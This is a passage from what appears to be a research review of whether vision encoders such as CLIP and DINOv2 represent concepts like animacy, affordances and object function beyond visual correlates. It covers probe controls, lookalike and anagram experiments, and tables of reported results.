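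For the sparse norms, the score was the F1 of the ten features that the model ranked highest for each concept. For the Binder ratings, it was Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether predicted and actual ratings put things in the same order. The researchers then replaced the real norms with various kinds of nonsense. All these scores come from partial least squares regression, a linear method, tested on concepts left out of training:

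| What the model had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real norms | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real norms, with the norms themselves as input | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Random features, same number per concept | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Completely random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The main problem with the sparse norms is that the maximum score is low. Even with the correct answers as input, the method scored only 0.27 on McRae, partly because 67% of the features belong to only one concept each. If that concept is in the test set, the training set has no examples of the feature. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum, and the gap between 0.25 and 0.18 does not show that BERT captures one set of norms better than the other.

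The score of 0.10 for random features probably comes from frequency. If all 2,526 features had been equally likely, ten guesses would have given an F1 of about 0.005. Some features presumably remained more common than others, so the model could score higher by predicting those for every concept.

In another test, the researchers gave each concept random categories, so that a raven might become a fruit and a building. The score on McRae fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A small drop is expected because a raven has just three category features, and the average concept has 13 features in all, so changing a few can't move the score much.

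The dense ratings fail for a different reason. In the word-length test, the "rating" of a concept on an aspect was the difference between the lengths of their names. For "sun" and "bright", it is 3 letters. These ratings have nothing to do with meaning, yet their score was 0.71, almost as high as the 0.74 for real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect the many tied values are responsible. All three-letter words get identical ratings, and words of similar length get similar ones, so a model can do well by predicting roughly the same order for everything.

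The researchers could distinguish the real ratings from the word-length ratings with a different measure, which was how many of a concept's ten nearest neighbours in the norms were also its neighbours in the predictions. On Binder, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the word-length ratings 0.30. They conclude that the method detects which concepts are similar, but not which properties make them similar.

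This criticism applies only partly to the image probes. Oneata and colleagues scored each property separately, dropped properties with fewer than five concepts, and measured error size on Binder, so a model could not succeed just by predicting the same order for every concept. But an encoder that captures only which objects are similar could still do well on their test, as the food detector does.

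### Problems with the labels

Volunteers who produce feature norms leave out many features that are true of a concept. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck", which people list for giraffes and swans. When asked directly, most people also agree that it is true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. A probe scored against such norms would be marked wrong for correctly predicting that a cello has a long neck.

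Language models can fill these gaps. Suresh and colleagues used two of them to check about 6.4 million pairs of concepts and features, which raised the average number of features per concept from about 20 to about 700 and cut the share of features belonging to only one concept from 78% to 5%. They then picked 1,424 comparisons where the original and completed norms gave different answers about which of two things was more like a third. People's judgements matched the completed norms in 86% of them.

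But such labels are hard to check where they matter most. People disagreed on about 40% of the pairs in a sample, so the researchers measured the models' accuracy only on the pairs where everyone agreed. Taste and danger probably produce many of the disagreements. In Oneata and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's output was occasionally "sometimes", which a program then had to convert to true or false.

GPT-4o also based its answers on a name and a short definition, without seeing a photograph. Its labels therefore reflect what people write about a kind of thing, which may favour text models when they are compared with vision models.

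Averaging each concept's photographs also hides differences between individual objects. If a database contains photographs of a ripe banana and a rotten one, both go into a single "banana" vector with one label. The encoder may well distinguish them, but a probe trained on the averages can't show whether it does. To find out whether an encoder represents how something tastes, and not just what kind of food it is, researchers would need to label and test each photograph separately.

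### An order for the tests

The cheapest checks should come first, since a failure can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Have several people check the labels, for each photograph if the property varies between them. If they cannot agree, a probe's score on those labels has no clear meaning.
2. Compare the probe with random guessing and with constant "yes" and "no" answers. Beating all of them rules out frequency as the whole explanation.
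3. Repeat the test with an untrained copy of the encoder. If the trained encoder does no better, the score comes from the architecture, the images or the probe.
4. If photographs of the same objects appear in training and testing, give each kind of object a random label. A low score on these labels rules out memorisation. If every test object is new, this step adds nothing.
5. Shuffle the real labels within each category. If the real probe does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, category is enough to explain its score.
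6. Train and test within each category, using balanced accuracy or AUC. Success rules out the broad category as the whole explanation, but not finer ones such as desserts.
7. Add colour, brightness, size and background to a baseline, and measure what the encoder contributes beyond them. A clear gain means that these features are not enough, at least in the form that the baseline measures.
8. Leave out whole categories during training. If a probe trained on weapons and tools can separate dangerous from harmless animals, it has learned more than a list of dangerous kinds. It may still rely on a visible feature that the categories share, such as sharp points, which knives have in common with teeth and claws.

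## Whether the concept survives when appearance is held fixed or made misleading

Probe controls have to work with ordinary photographs, in which an object's look and its other properties usually go together. Researchers can also choose or make images in which the two come apart. Suppose the property is being a living animal, and the starting point is a photograph of a cow. A cow-shaped mug looks like the cow but isn't alive, while a butterfly is alive but looks nothing like a cow. Adding a second cow and a plain mug completes a two-by-two design. The three views predict how close to the first cow an encoder will place each image:

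| Image | Looks like the cow? | Living animal? | If images alone are enough | If encoders also need language | If encoders learn only correlates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cow | Yes | Yes | Close | Close | Close |
| Cow-shaped mug | Yes | No | Far, among the mugs | Far, but only after training on captions | Close |
| Butterfly | No | Yes | Closer than a plain mug | Closer than a plain mug, but only after training on captions | No closer than a plain mug |
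| Plain mug | No | No | Far | Far | Far |

The views make different predictions only for the cow-shaped mug and the butterfly. The prediction for language is the least certain, because a caption for a cow-shaped mug will probably contain both "cow" and "mug". The mug has to resemble the cow without matching it exactly, since no encoder can separate identical images.

Psychologists have tested animacy, the property of being alive, with fixed or misleading appearances more than any other property. It is an easier case than function or price because living things usually look alive. Animacy also has several dimensions. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* separates looking like an animal from having agency. A cow-shaped mug, for example, looks like an animal but has no agency. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) found in *The nature of the animacy organization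 in human ventral temporal cortex* that animal-like looks and perceived agency each explained part of how human visual cortex arranges animals.

### Mugs shaped like cows

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) assembled nine sets of three images for *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*. Each set contained an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, such as a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The lookalike had the same size, function and use as the ordinary object but looked like the animal.

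The researchers ran the 27 images through VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two older networks trained on ImageNet's category labels. They also asked people to arrange the images on a screen by similarity, and scanned people's brains while they looked at them. For the networks and the scans, they measured the distance between each pair of images as

d(i, j) = 1 − r(i, j),

where r is the correlation between the two vectors or the two patterns of brain activity. They then correlated the 351 distances with two ideal patterns. In the animacy pattern, lookalikes sit with ordinary objects, and in the appearance pattern they sit with animals.

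Both networks followed the animacy pattern (correlations of 0.73 for VGG-19 and 0.55 for GoogLeNet) but not the appearance pattern (−0.04 and −0.01). People's arrangements fitted both patterns, animacy (0.66) better than appearance (0.41).

Unlike people's judgments, activity in their ventral occipitotemporal cortex, part of the visual cortex, fitted the appearance pattern better, even when the task was to report whether each image showed a living animal. The front part of the region also carried some information about animacy. People therefore know that a cow-shaped mug is a mug even though their visual cortex groups it with cows. Similarly, an encoder could group the mug with cows and still belong to a larger model that names it correctly.

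In a follow-up study, *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) measured when this grouping appears. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 people viewing the same images, and for each moment trained a classifier to tell two of the three kinds of image apart. It separated lookalikes from ordinary objects almost as well as it separated animals from ordinary objects, and its accuracy first peaked 108 milliseconds after the image appeared for lookalikes and 104 for animals. It was much worse at separating lookalikes from animals, particularly between 80 and 272 milliseconds. Such an early effect probably doesn't depend on slow feedback within the brain, so a lack of feedback connections is unlikely to explain why the networks behave differently.

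### Whether the networks know that it is a mug

The networks grouped the objects by what they are despite their misleading look, but this does not rule out the correlate view. A cow-shaped mug resembles a cow only in its overall form and in features such as eyes and legs, while its smooth glaze and handle resemble those of other mugs. A network that relied on such local detail would group it with the mugs without representing what mugs are for.

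Several of Bracci and colleagues' results favour this explanation. The networks' representations matched the animacy pattern better than the appearance pattern at every layer, including the early ones, which mostly respond to simple features such as edges. Even in the raw pixels, a lookalike was closer to its ordinary counterpart than to the other objects. The main comparison also used the networks' last layer, which holds one score for each ImageNet class. "Coffee mug" is one of those classes, so the networks had learned from labels to group mugs together regardless of decoration.

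Simple edges can't be the whole explanation, however, because activity in the primary visual cortex, which responds to edges, fitted neither pattern. The networks also placed a cow-shaped mug closer to the cow than to the other eight animals, so their vectors still contained information about its resemblance to an animal, but that information had little influence on the broad grouping.

In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) looked for a kind of training that would make a network group lookalikes with animals. Most of their tests used AlexNet, a small network from 2012. They started with a version trained on ImageNet, retrained its last two layers in various ways, and compared it with networks that differed in their original training or design. The 99 test images, 33 of each kind, were not used in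 training. The table gives each network's correlation with the two ideal patterns and the average distance of lookalikes from animals and from ordinary objects. Distances are scaled so that the average over all pairs is 1.

| Network | Fit to appearance pattern | Fit to animacy pattern | Distance to animals | Distance to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
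| Retrained to class lookalikes as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Retrained to class lookalikes as objects | 0.13 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Retrained on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 0.03 | 0.53 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Trained on images with misleading textures | 0.07 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Trained on Ecoset, a collection with more everyday categories | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
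| AlexNet with added feedback connections | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP image encoder | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Only the network explicitly trained on lookalikes reproduced the human pattern. It also best matched activity in the front part of the visual region, though the correlation was just 0.18, compared with 0.11 or less for the others. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people may learn the grouping in childhood, since many infants meet toy animals before real ones, but their results would fit equally well with a bias that evolved because missing a predator is dangerous.

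The distances for three of the retrained networks have a simple meaning. These networks have only two outputs, and the correlation between two lists of two numbers is always 1 or −1. Each distance therefore records only whether the network put both images in the same class. If it sorted the ordinary animals and objects correctly, the share of lookalikes that it classed as objects is the distance to animals divided by the sum of the two distances. For the network that never saw lookalikes in retraining, this is

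1.62 / (1.62 + 0.38) = 0.81,

or about four in five. The network taught to class them as animals still put about a quarter of the new ones with objects. Its score in the table is therefore mostly a measure of how well it learned the classification that it was taught, although Duyck and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend one layer earlier.

Training on images with misleading textures most directly tests the role of local detail. Texture no longer indicates category in these altered images, so the network has to use other cues. When shape and texture conflict, AlexNet follows shape 43% of the time if trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and about 73% of the time if trained on the altered images. The version trained on altered images still grouped the lookalikes with objects almost exactly as the ordinary version did. This seems to rule out texture as the cause, but only if the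 altered training taught the network to use overall shape.

CLIP placed lookalikes equally far from animals and objects. Compared with AlexNet, it moved them towards animals, although on the language view captions should move them towards things that share their use. Captions may also explain this shift, since people who photograph a cow-shaped mug tend to mention the cow. A captioning program built on CLIP described the mug as "a coffee cup with a cow on it" and mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine lookalikes. But CLIP also differs from AlexNet in its size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

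### One image, two interpretations

Lookalikes separate animacy from animal form, but they don't control for texture, curvature and other simple features. Visual anagrams come closer to controlling for these. Each is a single image that people recognise as one thing upright and another when rotated.

To make them, an image generator estimates the noise twice at each step, once for the image x with the prompt "dog" and once for the rotated image Rx with the prompt "boot". It turns the second estimate back and averages the two:

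ε = ½ [ ε(x, "dog") + R⁻¹ ε(Rx, "boot") ].

Removing the averaged noise makes the picture look more like a dog in one orientation and more like a boot in the other. Most attempts fail, so people have to pick out the convincing results.

In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) generated several thousand images and kept six pairs: dog and boot, duck and aeroplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat. Each pair is a single image shown at two rotations. Rotating an image doesn't change its colours, brightness, area, texture or amount of curvature, so none of these can distinguish the dog from the boot.

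In two memory experiments, people saw five of these pictures for a second and, after a three-second gap, had to find the one that had changed. They were 3.7 and 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the change was between an animal and an object than when it stayed within one category. A rabbit turning into a boot was easier to notice than a rabbit turning into a dog, even though the dog and the boot were the same image.

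Four search experiments gave stronger results. People found a target 79 to 124 milliseconds faster when the pictures around it differed from it in animacy. When Boger and Firestone replaced the pictures with the names of the things they showed, the advantage disappeared (−6 milliseconds, compared with 114 for the pictures), so reading the names is not enough to produce the effect.

Rotation does change some visible features, including an image's orientation, its ratio of height to width and its centre of mass. The anagrams in *Controlling for everything* showed a typically large thing in one orientation and a small one in the other, such as an elephant and a rabbit, and the picture of the large thing always had the higher centre of mass. In *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, Davis (2026) reduced four of the pairs to silhouettes and asked 32 people which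 of two shapes was larger on the screen. They answered more slowly when the larger shape had the lower centre of mass, just as if it had shown a small object. The effect was smaller than with the original anagrams, so centre of mass probably explains only part of the earlier result. People also saw various objects in the silhouettes, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to centre of mass alone.

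Boger and Firestone ran a similar check on the animacy anagrams with 145 people. The full pictures gave an advantage of 76 milliseconds, while silhouettes gave 2 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. But these silhouettes were convex hulls, the shapes a rubber band would make if stretched around each object. They preserve the object's height and width but remove the gaps between legs and everything inside the outline, so the check doesn't cover whether legs point down, where the eyes are, or which side the light seems to come from.

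A different conceptual distinction could also explain the effects, because all six animals are natural and all six objects are man-made. In their reply to reviewers, Boger and Firestone accept this possibility and suggest testing natural things that are not alive, such as rocks and lakes.

Their conclusion that vision represents animacy beyond its simpler correlates is compatible with Bracci and colleagues' finding that visual cortex follows appearance, because the studies separate animacy from different things. In an anagram, the dog looks like an animal and the boot does not, so animal appearance changes along with animacy. A cow-shaped mug looks like an animal but is not one. The human visual system therefore seems to respond to whether something looks like an animal, which involves more than texture or curvature but is not the same as being alive.

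### Vision models and anagrams

No one appears to have published results for a vision model on the animacy anagrams. Two studies have tested models on other anagrams, but every picture in both studies shows an animal, so animacy never varies.

*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLaVA models, which connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model, on 50 images made to look like a duck or a rabbit depending on their orientation. As each image was rotated step by step, the animal that the model was most likely to name switched at a particular angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 images, depending on the model. Rotating pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side produced no such switch. However, the answers came from the language model, and hints in the question also changed them. For example, adding "It's Easter" made "rabbit" more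 likely.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used a different kind of anagram. They cut a picture into 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it recognises both animals in a pair. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed one time in 81, or about 1.2%. These are some of the results for 72 pairs:

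| Model | What it learned from | Pairs with both animals right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2, base | Images | 61.1 |
| SigLIP, base | Images and captions | 77.8 |

The label-trained ViT-B/16 and SigLIP classify ordinary ImageNet photographs about equally well (76.4% and 75.0%), so the difference between them comes from how they use the arrangement of parts. DINOv2 learned to use that arrangement without captions, although Doshi and colleagues needed a classifier trained on labels to read out its answers.

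They also compared the vectors directly, using pairs of images that varied in whether they shared a category and whether they shared pieces. In ResNet-50, the vectors for a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were closer than those for two wolves made from different pieces, even at the last layer. EVA-CLIP, a large caption-trained model, showed the same pattern in early layers, but by the later layers the two wolves were closer and sharing pieces no longer mattered.

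Doshi and colleagues found that training a network on misleading textures makes it classify by shape rather than texture more often but barely improves its ability to recognise both animals in an anagram. This shift can happen simply because the network uses texture less, without it getting better at detecting how the parts fit together. The AlexNet in Duyck and colleagues' test, which was trained on misleading textures, may therefore still have relied on local detail when it grouped cow-shaped mugs with mugs.

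CLIP's middle position may also reflect language less than sensitivity to the whole form. DINOv2 could help decide between these explanations because it has much of this sensitivity but didn't learn from captions. If it also places lookalikes midway between animals and objects, captions are probably not necessary for that result. Duyck and colleagues tested an AlexNet trained on images alone, which didn't group lookalikes with animals, but it is a far weaker model than DINOv2.

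The animacy anagrams would be easy to run on an encoder. One could train a probe to separate animals from objects in ordinary photographs, then apply it to both orientations of each anagram. A probe that relied only on features unaffected by rotation would give both orientations the same label. It would be right about exactly one of them, so it would score 50% on single images and zero on complete pairs. A probe that guessed at random would get both images right in a quarter of the pairs on average. With only six pairs, it would get four or more pairs right about 4% of the time, so a convincing test would need more pairs. The test would also need ordinary pictures of dogs and boots rotated by the same angles, to check that the probe wasn't responding to the rotation itself.

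Success would rule out texture and colour as the explanation, but not category, since the probe's training labels already mark dogs as animals.

### Separating function from looks

Direct comparisons between vectors avoid this problem because they don't use labels. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features in the ventral visual stream*, a brain-scanning study by Martin, Douglas and colleagues (2018), used objects whose visual similarity and similarity in meaning varied separately. For example, a hairdryer looks like a gun but is closer in meaning to a comb, because people use both on their hair. Activity in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual region, reflected visual similarity, while activity in the perirhinal cortex, deeper in the temporal lobe, reflected both kinds.

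The corresponding test for an encoder, offered here as a proposal, is whether

cos(hairdryer, comb) > cos(hairdryer, gun).

A model could not pass this test just by recognising each object, since belonging to the category "hairdryer" does not make an object's vector resemble a comb's. But combs and hairdryers also appear in the same bathrooms, which could make their vectors similar. Adding a toothbrush would help separate shared use from shared surroundings, because it is also kept in bathrooms but is not used on hair. Triplets with look-alike distractors allow a similar comparison, but their related objects need not have the same use.

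The lookalike results come closest to showing that a model encodes function. In both VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, a cow-shaped mug was closer to the ordinary mug, which has the same use, than to the other eight objects. But the two mugs also share a material and a handle, and the raw pixels showed the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that either network represents drinking.

A stricter version would use objects that share a purpose but no parts or materials, such as a candle and a torch, or a sundial and a digital watch. Each object would need a distractor that looks like it but has a different use, such as a stick of chalk for the candle. The numerals on the sundial and the watch would have to be removed, because an encoder could otherwise match the two by their writing.

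Toy tools would test the opposite case, in which the look stays similar and the function changes. A toy hammer is shaped like a real one but can't drive a nail. If the toy is bright plastic, an encoder can tell the two apart by colour and shine. Researchers could make those cues unreliable by including real hammers with bright plastic handles and toys painted to look like wood and steel. An encoder that relied on colour would then misclassify both kinds. One that got most of them right would be using some other visible sign, perhaps the thickness of the head or wear from use. Such a sign is still only a correlate of function, but it is more closely connected with what the hammer can do.

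## Whether models encode an object's function or only its shape and parts

An object's "function" can mean what it can be used for or what it was made for, and some researchers use the word for the effect the object has on other objects. An encoder could capture one of these without the others. For example, the thickness of a hammer's head helps show whether the hammer can drive a nail, but not whether anyone made it for that purpose.

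The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea of affordances, which he defined as what an environment offers an animal. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) gives the example of a flat surface at knee height, which a person can sit on. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) points out that one animal may be able to grasp or climb something that another cannot. An encoder given only a picture of an object can at best encode what the object affords a typical user.

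*Weakly-Supervised Learning of Dense Functional Correspondences* (Stojanov, Zhao et al., 2025) defines function as the effect an object can have on another object or substance. By this definition, striking with a hammer is a function, but holding the hammer is only an affordance.

An object's parts can reveal its affordances and effects. For example, a handle shows that a hand can hold the object, and a thin, hard edge suggests that it can cut bread. Parts can't settle what the object was designed for, since a trowel made for laying one foundation stone at a ceremony can have the same blade and handle as a bricklayer's. Other functions depend on convention, such as when chess players agree to use a bottle cap in place of a lost pawn. Experiments on vision models have mostly tested affordances and effects, where shape is most informative.

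### Labelling the parts of tools

*Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a probe can find the part of a tool that supports a given action. It used the UMD dataset (11,800 training and 14,020 test images), which labels the image regions for seven affordances, such as cutting and grasping. These labels apply to parts of objects, unlike the "functional" norms that Oneata and colleagues used, which apply to whole kinds of object.

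The researchers froze each encoder, combined its features from four evenly spaced layers, and trained a single linear layer to label every location. For each affordance, the score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions,

IoU = |predicted ∩ true| / |predicted ∪ true|,

which they then averaged. If a probe marks 100 pixels as "cut", the blade covers 120, and 80 pixels are in both, the score is 80/140, or 0.57.

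Across six encoders of similar size, those that had done better on earlier tests of 3D geometry also did better on UMD. DINOv2 had the highest geometry scores. Zhang and colleagues then gave the probes estimates of depth and surface direction from a separate program. This raised the scores, especially for CLIP and SigLIP, but DINOv2 gained little, presumably because its features already contained much of that information.

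Zhang and colleagues conclude that geometry is the basis of reasoning about affordances. But a knife's blade is labeled "cut" and its handle "grasp", so a probe that detects blades and handles would score well even if the encoder did not connect blades with cutting. The gain from depth fits this explanation, because depth conveys a part's shape but not its use. Six encoders are also too few to show that the ranking is due to geometry rather than some other strength of the DINO family.

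To see how each encoder organises parts, the researchers also found the main directions along which the patch vectors of a mug vary, then applied them to more complex scenes. In DINOv3, these directions separated handles, rims and other parts, even across different materials. In SAM, a model trained to outline objects, they mostly picked out boundaries, and in Stable Diffusion they followed smooth surfaces. CLIP's middle layers contained some geometry, but its deeper layers contained object categories instead.

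### The mug-handle test

DINOv3 might separate handles from rims by detecting their shapes, or by recognising mugs and using what it has learned about where their parts are. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues took the vector for one patch of a mug's handle and measured its cosine similarity to patches in other pictures, which showed the same objects from two viewpoints. Little more than ring-like shapes were visible from one viewpoint, while the objects were recognisable from the other.

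In the bare view, the handle patch matched every ring strongly, whatever the ring's material or colour. When the whole objects were visible, the match was much weaker for rings that did not belong to a cup. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the rest of the object can change a ring's vector.

This shows that DINOv3 encodes more than local shape, but the extra information could be about either use or identity. If it were about use, the mug's handle should still match the handle of a jug or a suitcase, which people also hold, but no longer match a roll of tape. If it were about identity, only the handles of cups should still match strongly. The result fits identity better but doesn't settle the question, because Zhang and colleagues divide the rings only by whether they belong to a cup, not by whether people use them as handles.

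Some of the drop may also come from the change of viewpoint, since a ring looks different from another angle. Covering the rest of each object without moving the camera would be a better test. The evidence consists only of heat maps for example scenes, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

### Verbs in an image generator

Zhang and colleagues looked in Flux, a text-to-image generator, for information about how objects are used. Its cross-attention controls how strongly each word in the prompt is linked to each region of the picture. It linked verbs such as "hold" and "support" to the places where a person and an object touch, and nouns to the objects themselves.

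The researchers used Flux Kontext, a version of Flux that edits existing pictures, to get an attention map for a particular action. They gave it a photograph and an instruction such as "add a hand to hold the knife", then recorded the attention for the verb. The attention fell on plausible regions even when the model failed to draw the hand.

They compared these maps with AGD20K, a dataset of heat maps showing where people interact with objects. They also combined each map with DINOv3's features, splitting the object's features into components that roughly correspond to parts and using the component that best matched the verb's attention. Neither version was trained on affordances. In the table, KLD measures how far a predicted map diverges from the true one, SIM measures their overlap, and NSS measures how strongly the prediction stands out at the correct places.

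| Method | Training for the task | KLD (lower is better) | SIM (higher is better) | NSS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-View-AG | Images of people using objects | 1.787 | 0.285 | 0.829 |
| LOCATE | Images of people using objects | 1.405 | 0.372 | 1.157 |
| AffordanceLLM | Marked affordance regions | 1.463 | 0.377 | 1.070 |
| Flux Kontext, verb attention | None | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
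| Flux Kontext with DINOv3 | None | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |

Verb attention alone came close to Cross-View-AG. Adding DINOv3's parts improved all three scores, though LOCATE was still better on each of them.

Flux therefore contains information about where actions take place, not just about the shape of a knife. It could have learned this from captioned pictures of people using things. But the prompt names both the action and the object, so the model doesn't have to infer from the picture that a knife is for cutting. The attention for "cut" could also fall on the blade just because blades touch food in pictures with "cutting" in the caption. A map of where an action happens is therefore not by itself evidence that the model represents what the action achieves.

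### Matching parts by what they do

Stojanov and colleagues tested effects more directly by matching parts across different kinds of object. A kettle and a bottle can both pour, so the tip of the kettle's spout should match the mouth of the bottle, and the base of the spout should match the base of the bottle's neck.

To find the correct matches, annotators lined up 3D models of the two objects as if both were pouring along the same path. Points on the two pouring parts correspond if they end up close together. The researchers did this for 950 pairs of models covering 24 functions, which gave more than 1,800 pairs of test images. About 85% of the pairs involved different kinds of object.

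Neither DINOv2 nor a vision-language model is enough to match points between objects by function. DINOv2 can match fine detail between similar objects, such as two cars, but is less accurate across categories. It also gives a kettle the same vectors whether the question is about pouring or holding. A vision-language model can draw a box around the part that pours, but it can't match individual points inside the box.

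The researchers therefore trained a small network that combines DINOv2's features with CLIP's text vector for the function. They first had GPT-4 list the part that performs each function in each kind of object, and had CogVLM, a vision-language model, locate those parts in pictures of 3D models. The training pulls together the features of parts with the same function. It also matches two views of the same object, which keeps different points on a spout distinct.

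The table shows some of the results on the synthetic test images. A match counts as correct if it lies within 23 pixels of the right place, and the network takes images 224 pixels wide. The F1 scores come from a harder version of the test, in which the method also has to find the relevant parts.

| Method | Points matched correctly (%) | Best F1 when finding the parts too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.5 | 0.416 |
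| Stable Diffusion features | 29.8 | 0.479 |
| DINOv2 features | 38.1 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 within CogVLM's boxes | 41.6 | 0.678 |
| New network, function training only | 28.7 | 0.575 |
| New network, spatial training only | 47.0 | 0.610 |
| New network, both | 48.6 | 0.768 |

Without any extra training, DINOv2 matched more than twice as many points as expected by chance. Parts that do the same job often look alike, so this result doesn't show that DINOv2 groups parts by their effects. Stojanov and colleagues base their method on that resemblance. Training on function made the largest difference when the network had to find the right part, but in that task the knowledge that spouts pour came from GPT-4.

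One comparison in the study suggests that even models with language training find parts more easily than functions. The researchers gave ManipVQA, a vision-language model trained for robotic tasks, the name of either a part, such as a spout, or the function, and then matched points within the box it drew. They got 34.6% right with the part name and 25.9% with the function name.

### Affordance axes in CLIP

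CLIP shows a similar gap between recognising an object and linking it to a use. *CRAFT* (Chen, Lin and Aakur, 2025) gave models a verb and five photographs, only one of which showed an object suitable for that action. CLIP chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It scored 100% when given the right object's name instead of the verb. CLIP's errors therefore came mostly from failing to link the verb to a suitable object, such as "cut" to "knife", rather than from failing to recognise the objects in the photographs.

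That test depends on the text encoder as well as the image encoder. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, provide results that help to separate the two. Their system, A4D, encodes a description of an affordance, such as "graspable", and a description of its opposite. If the two text vectors are z₁ and z₀, the line between them is the affordance axis, and an image with vector z has the position

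λ = (z − z₀) · (z₁ − z₀) / |z₁ − z₀|².

The position is 0 at the opposite and 1 at the affordance, and the system answers "yes" for anything above one half. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on labelled images to bring each image closer to the correct description. They also tried fine-tuning only one of the two encoders. These are the percentages of correct answers, where "new" means absent from the fine-tuning:

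| Model | Known affordance, known object | Known affordance, new object | New affordance, known object | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 48.1 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| Image encoder fine-tuned | 87.5 | 86.9 | 50.8 | 66.5 |
| Text encoder fine-tuned | 96.2 | 84.4 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Both fine-tuned | 94.2 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 78.9 | 79.4 | 85.4 | 82.5 |

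Without fine-tuning, CLIP did no better than a coin toss on known affordances and objects. Siva and colleagues take this as a sign that its pretrained similarities do not capture functional distinctions. But fine-tuning the text encoder alone raised accuracy to 96.2%. This changed only the text vectors, not the image vectors they are compared with, which is much like fitting a linear probe for each affordance. CLIP's image vectors must therefore already have contained information that separated most of the pictures, but the original text vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

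That information also generalized to new kinds of object, with 84.4% accuracy, though it could still consist of visible features such as size and the presence of a handle. The fine-tuned models did much worse on new affordances, so they seem to have learned each affordance separately rather than a general way to infer use from appearance. In a separate test, fine-tuning on only 16 labelled images raised accuracy on a held-out affordance from about 70% to over 92%.

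The scores for new affordances are also hard to interpret because one answer may be much more common than the other. An older vision-language model, ViLT, got only 18.2% right on new affordances of known objects. Each question has two possible answers, so reversing all of ViLT's answers would have given 81.8%, which suggests such an imbalance. If so, giving the more common answer every time might beat A4D's 60.8%.

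A4D also illustrates the problem of leaving the user out. When the system needs labels for a new affordance, it prompts a vision-language model to judge what a robot could do. The prompt gives two example robots, a four-legged machine without an arm and a robot arm with a gripper. Only the robot arm could grasp a mug. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) found that vision-language models are too conservative in such judgments, especially when a robot would use a tool in a new way. One would expect this error from models that rely on how people usually use things.

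### The 15-attribute screen

DINOv2's failure on 12 of the 15 attributes in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* may look like evidence that it encodes little about use. How much it shows depends on the test. For each attribute, the study trained a ridge regression, a linear probe that penalises large weights, on four fifths of 1,200 photographs and tested it on the rest, in five rotations. The score is

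R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. An encoder passed if its score was above 0.

The study applied the same screen to DreamSim, which combines several image encoders and learned from people's judgments of similarity, and to CLIP's text vectors for captions of the photographs. These are seven of the 15 attributes:

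| Attribute | DINOv2 | DreamSim | CLIP text vectors of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an animal | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Real size | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| A person could walk into it | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Can be held | −1.74 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Can be ridden | −2.09 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Is metal | −1.52 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Brightness of the image | −1.24 | 0.74 | −0.04 |

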